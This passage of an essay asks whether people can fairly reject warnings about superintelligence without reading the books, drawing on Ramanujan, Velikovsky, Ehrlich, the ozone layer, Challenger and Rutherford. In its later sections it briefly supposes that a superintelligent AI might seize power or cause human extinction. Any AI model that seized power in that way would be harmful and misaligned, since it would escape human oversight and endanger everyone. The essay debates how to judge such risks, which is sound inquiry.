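Martin couldn't use most of this list. He could check which program an author had used, but only an expert can tell that a technique is too weak or that a paper contradicts a known result. Aaronson says he spent four months proving one impossibility result, and that it later let him reject a paper or two without reading them. Even experts disagree about how to apply the signs. When a reader objected that a celebrated 2002 paper on testing for prime numbers would have failed three of them, Aaronson answered that he had immediately seen a big new idea in it.

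He says that a paper can fail several of the tests and still be right, and he knows of two physicists who wrote breakthrough papers without TeX. He also worries that people will remember him as the reactionary who failed to recognise a new Ramanujan.

### Ramanujan's letters

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in the Madras port office with no university degree. In January 1913 he wrote to G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge, enclosing about 120 results and almost no proofs. According to the usual account, he had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, who didn't help him. Nobody knows how carefully they looked at what he sent. M. J. M. Hill, a professor in London, did look at some of his work and concluded that he had ability but was making mistakes with infinite series.

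Hardy suspected a fraud at first. Some of the formulas were familiar and others he could prove with effort, but a few were unlike anything he had seen. That evening he went through them with his colleague J. E. Littlewood, and they decided the writer was a genius. Hardy later said the strangest formulas had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society four years later.

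Ramanujan's letters would have failed several quick tests. He gave few proofs and used little recent work, and some of what he claimed about prime numbers was wrong. In his second letter he told Hardy that, on his theory, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 and so on for ever adds up to −1/12, and joked that Hardy would want to send him to an asylum. (Mathematicians can give this a precise sense, but it looks like a blunder to anybody who doesn't know how.)

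Hardy took Ramanujan seriously after picking out some of his formulas and testing them, without reading everything he had written. He could do this because a mathematician can prove a formula or at least try some numbers in it. A book about superintelligence contains few claims that a reader can test in an evening. Reading may not be enough either, since Hill examined some of Ramanujan's work before replying and still underestimated him.

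### The Velikovsky affair

Immanuel Velikovsky, whose ancient history Alexander found so convincing, is the standard example of an author whom scientists condemned unread. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky, a psychoanalyst by training, claimed that a huge piece of Jupiter broke off about 3,500 years ago and became a comet. He said the comet passed close to the Earth several times, briefly stopped the planet's rotation, parted the Red Sea and dropped edible carbohydrates on the Israelites before it became the planet Venus.

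Harlow Shapley, who directed the Harvard Observatory, refused to read Velikovsky's work when Velikovsky asked for his opinion. According to *Some Should Not Be Heard* (Wasserman, 1977), a book review for Harvard's student newspaper, Shapley nevertheless told a colleague that the work's conclusions were "pretty obviously based on incompetent data". Wasserman also reports that Shapley encouraged Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin, an astronomer on his staff, to write a hostile review before she had read the book, and that many years later she still called Velikovsky's books nonsense while admitting that she hadn't read any of them.

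According to The Astrophysics Spectator, Payne-Gaposchkin rebutted Eric Larrabee's article summarising the book, which *Harper's* had published in January 1950. So at first she was in much the same position as someone who attacks Yudkowsky and Soares after reading a magazine feature about them.

The astronomers were right that the book was wrong. An essay in the London Review of Books explains that Velikovsky's account of the planets' movements required electromagnetic forces that don't exist, and that a comet's tail can't drop oil or manna on a desert. There was also no sign that such enormous disasters had happened so recently. Carl Sagan, who did take on the argument in detail, pointed out that anything thrown out of Jupiter in this way would have broken up into dust and small particles. Venus turned out to be very hot, as Velikovsky had predicted, but its thick atmosphere is the reason.

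Shapley didn't need to read the book to know most of this. Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets with great accuracy from a theory that was incompatible with Velikovsky's story, and a one-paragraph summary was enough to show the conflict. This is a very strong case of Aaronson's fourth sign. But Shapley also referred to "incompetent data." Velikovsky's data were ancient texts, and Shapley couldn't know how well Velikovsky had handled them without looking.

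Shapley and some of his colleagues then tried to stop the book's publication. They wrote to Macmillan, which also published science textbooks, and some of them threatened a boycott. Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky* says that few scientists called for one, but enough did to worry the company. Macmillan handed its bestseller to a rival publisher and let the editor go. A scientist who had praised the book and planned a planetarium show about it lost his museum post and never had another scientific job.

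Einstein, who knew Velikovsky, thought the book was crazy but called the pressure on the publisher "an evil thing to do." The pressure also failed to stop the book from selling. Velikovsky compared himself to Galileo and told students that the astronomers were repressing a traumatic memory. By 1974 Sagan and others had decided that ignoring and insulting him had made him a martyr, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited him to a public debate.

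Some of Velikovsky's supporters hadn't read him either. *Velikovsky's Worlds in Collision* (Hayton, 2012) describes a newspaper column in which George Sokolsky called Velikovsky's work a "fantastic book" after seeing only magazine excerpts. Sokolsky also attacked the scientists for bullying Macmillan, which he could do without reading the book, but he needed to read it before recommending it.

Isaac Asimov defended the scientists by saying that nobody needs to take such outsiders seriously because they are never right. Wasserman replies that if scientists never take outsiders seriously, it is presumptuous to say that they are never right. The same problem affects any filter that people apply without checking what it removes. Norman Storer, a sociologist, gives a better defence. He argues that scientists use their time better if they don't test every such claim in detail, and he doesn't claim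 that outsiders are always wrong.

### Do warnings of catastrophe usually fail?

The critic Alfred Kazin complained in the *New Yorker* that Velikovsky's success would encourage people to believe physicists' "irresponsible scare warnings" about nuclear war. Kazin grouped the physicists with a man who thought Venus had been a comet, apparently because both talked about the destruction of the world. Anyone who takes the outside view of AI has to decide whether to group warnings in this way.

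The best-known failure in the group is *The Population Bomb* (1968) by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Terrible famines occurred in that decade, but nothing on that scale, and the world's population has more than doubled since 1968. Plant breeders had developed much more productive wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

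Someone who ignored Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* because people had been predicting mass starvation since Malthus would have ended up with a more accurate view than many who read it. To spot the book's mistake, a reader needed to know about the new high-yield wheat, and she was more likely to learn about that from an agronomist than from Ehrlich.

Other warnings were sound. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, but governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Someone who sees no disaster today might count this as another false alarm. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold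 weather. Their managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke up the next day, killing its crew of seven.

Experts have also been wrong to dismiss a new technology. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of this, which annoyed him. While walking in London, he realised that if an atom hit by one neutron released two, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going. Twelve years later, bombs that used this kind of chain reaction destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

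Rutherford had done his reading and knew more about the nucleus than anyone alive. He was right that the methods physicists had in 1933 used far more energy than they produced, but he wrongly assumed that any other method would too. Someone who judges what AI could ever do from the systems of a particular year risks making the same mistake. Ehrlich made a similar mistake in the opposite direction when he assumed that farmers couldn't grow much more food.

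### Remembered cases and missing ones

These stories are a poor guide to how often quick rejections go wrong, because people remember cases like Ramanujan's, where the rejected work proved valuable, and rarely talk about the worthless letters that mathematicians threw away. For *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, Gans and Shepherd (1994) asked more than 140 leading economists, including every living Nobel winner in the subject, about papers that journals had rejected, and got plenty of bitter replies. Three journals had turned down George Akerlof's paper on the market for used cars, which later helped win him the Nobel prize. But Gans and Shepherd asked only economists who eventually succeeded, so their survey left out those who gave up after a third rejection and the many people who wrote bad papers.

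Some of the stories are also less impressive when someone checks them. In another essay, Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Alexander looks into the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who were ridiculed before they turned out to be right, and he isn't much impressed. He has an obvious interest in the answer because he recommends trusting the professors.

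Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so it is unfair to hold it against Yudkowsky and Soares that no such prediction has come true.

The failures can still be informative, depending on how confident the predictions were. Suppose ten independent warnings had each given a 10 percent chance of extinction by some date that has now passed. If all ten were accurate, humanity would still have had a 35 percent chance of surviving the lot, so survival says little against them. If they had each given a 95 percent chance, the probability of surviving all ten would be about one in ten trillion. A record like that would be a good reason to distrust people who announce near-certain doom, which is bad for Ruth's brother. It would be a much weaker reason to distrust someone like Hinton. (Some philosophers object even to this, since nobody could have observed the alternative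 to surviving.)

Disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem. Ruth could look at how often engineers' warnings about dams, aircraft and reactors turned out to be right. She would learn something about engineers from that record, but she would have to decide how similar a superintelligence is to those technologies.

### What a quick filter needs

Editors and mathematicians can reject work quickly for reasons that don't all carry over to the AI books.

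Editors see a great many submissions, and few are any good. *Science* and *Science Advances* together received more than 50,000 in 2025. If one in a thousand claimed solutions to a famous problem is right, and a mathematician's quick test rejects 98 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones, only about one in 4,900 of the rejected papers will be right. If one in ten claimed solutions were right, about one in 45 of the rejected papers would be. That error rate might be acceptable for mathematical papers, but not for warnings that everyone might die.

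Nobody knows which of these situations the AI books are in. Most of the many prophecies of doom have been worthless, but books in which a leading computer scientist explains how his own field could end in disaster are much rarer. Someone who gets a great many letters from strangers can't read them all, but reading three books is manageable.

Mathematicians also know how bad proofs usually go wrong, because they have seen so many. Critics of the AI books have suggested some candidates for typical errors. Thorstad's point about the bank he wouldn't rob is close to Aaronson's third sign. If having a use for power were enough to make an agent seize it, most people would rob banks. The tenth sign could be a fair complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who conclude from a few informal premises that everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. It has less force against Russell, who claims much less.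 Nobody has an impossibility result about superintelligence nearly as solid as the astronomers' knowledge of the planets.

But Ruth couldn't raise these objections without reading the book. Thorstad had to study the argument before he could say that it proved too much, and defenders answer that a machine might lack the other values that stop people from robbing banks. Experts don't agree about these objections the way they agree about what makes a bad proof.

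A rejected author can usually try again, as Ramanujan had to several times, so a mistaken rejection does less harm. In the ecology study, authors whose papers were rejected at least once took 478 days on average to publish them, a delay that is frustrating but rarely disastrous. Second chances are especially useful when luck matters. Esarey's *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* used a computer simulation of peer review and found that chance strongly affects which papers journals accept.

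The argument about AI has had second chances too. People who ignored Bostrom could still meet the same idea in Russell or in a bestseller, so it won't be lost if Ruth reads something else. This works only if people judge the argument independently and some of them read the books. Aaronson could skip Deolalikar's paper because other experts were going through it line by line. If every AI researcher ignored the books because the others seemed unworried, none of them would check the argument, however many books it appeared in.

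People may also get no second chance to act on the argument. The ozone layer could recover because the damage was gradual and people noticed it. Korman expects plenty of smaller AI failures first, in which case people who wrongly reject the books today could change their minds after a bad accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one attempt at superintelligence. If they are right, rejecting the warning could be an irreversible mistake, like launching *Challenger*, rather than a temporary setback, like delaying an ecology paper.

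Finally, editors and mathematicians can find out how well their filters work. Siler and his colleagues could look up what happened to the rejected papers, and Aaronson says that in mathematics the truth comes out eventually. Martin has no earlier cases to compare with this one, and if he continues as he is, he won't learn of a mistake until it is too late to be useful.
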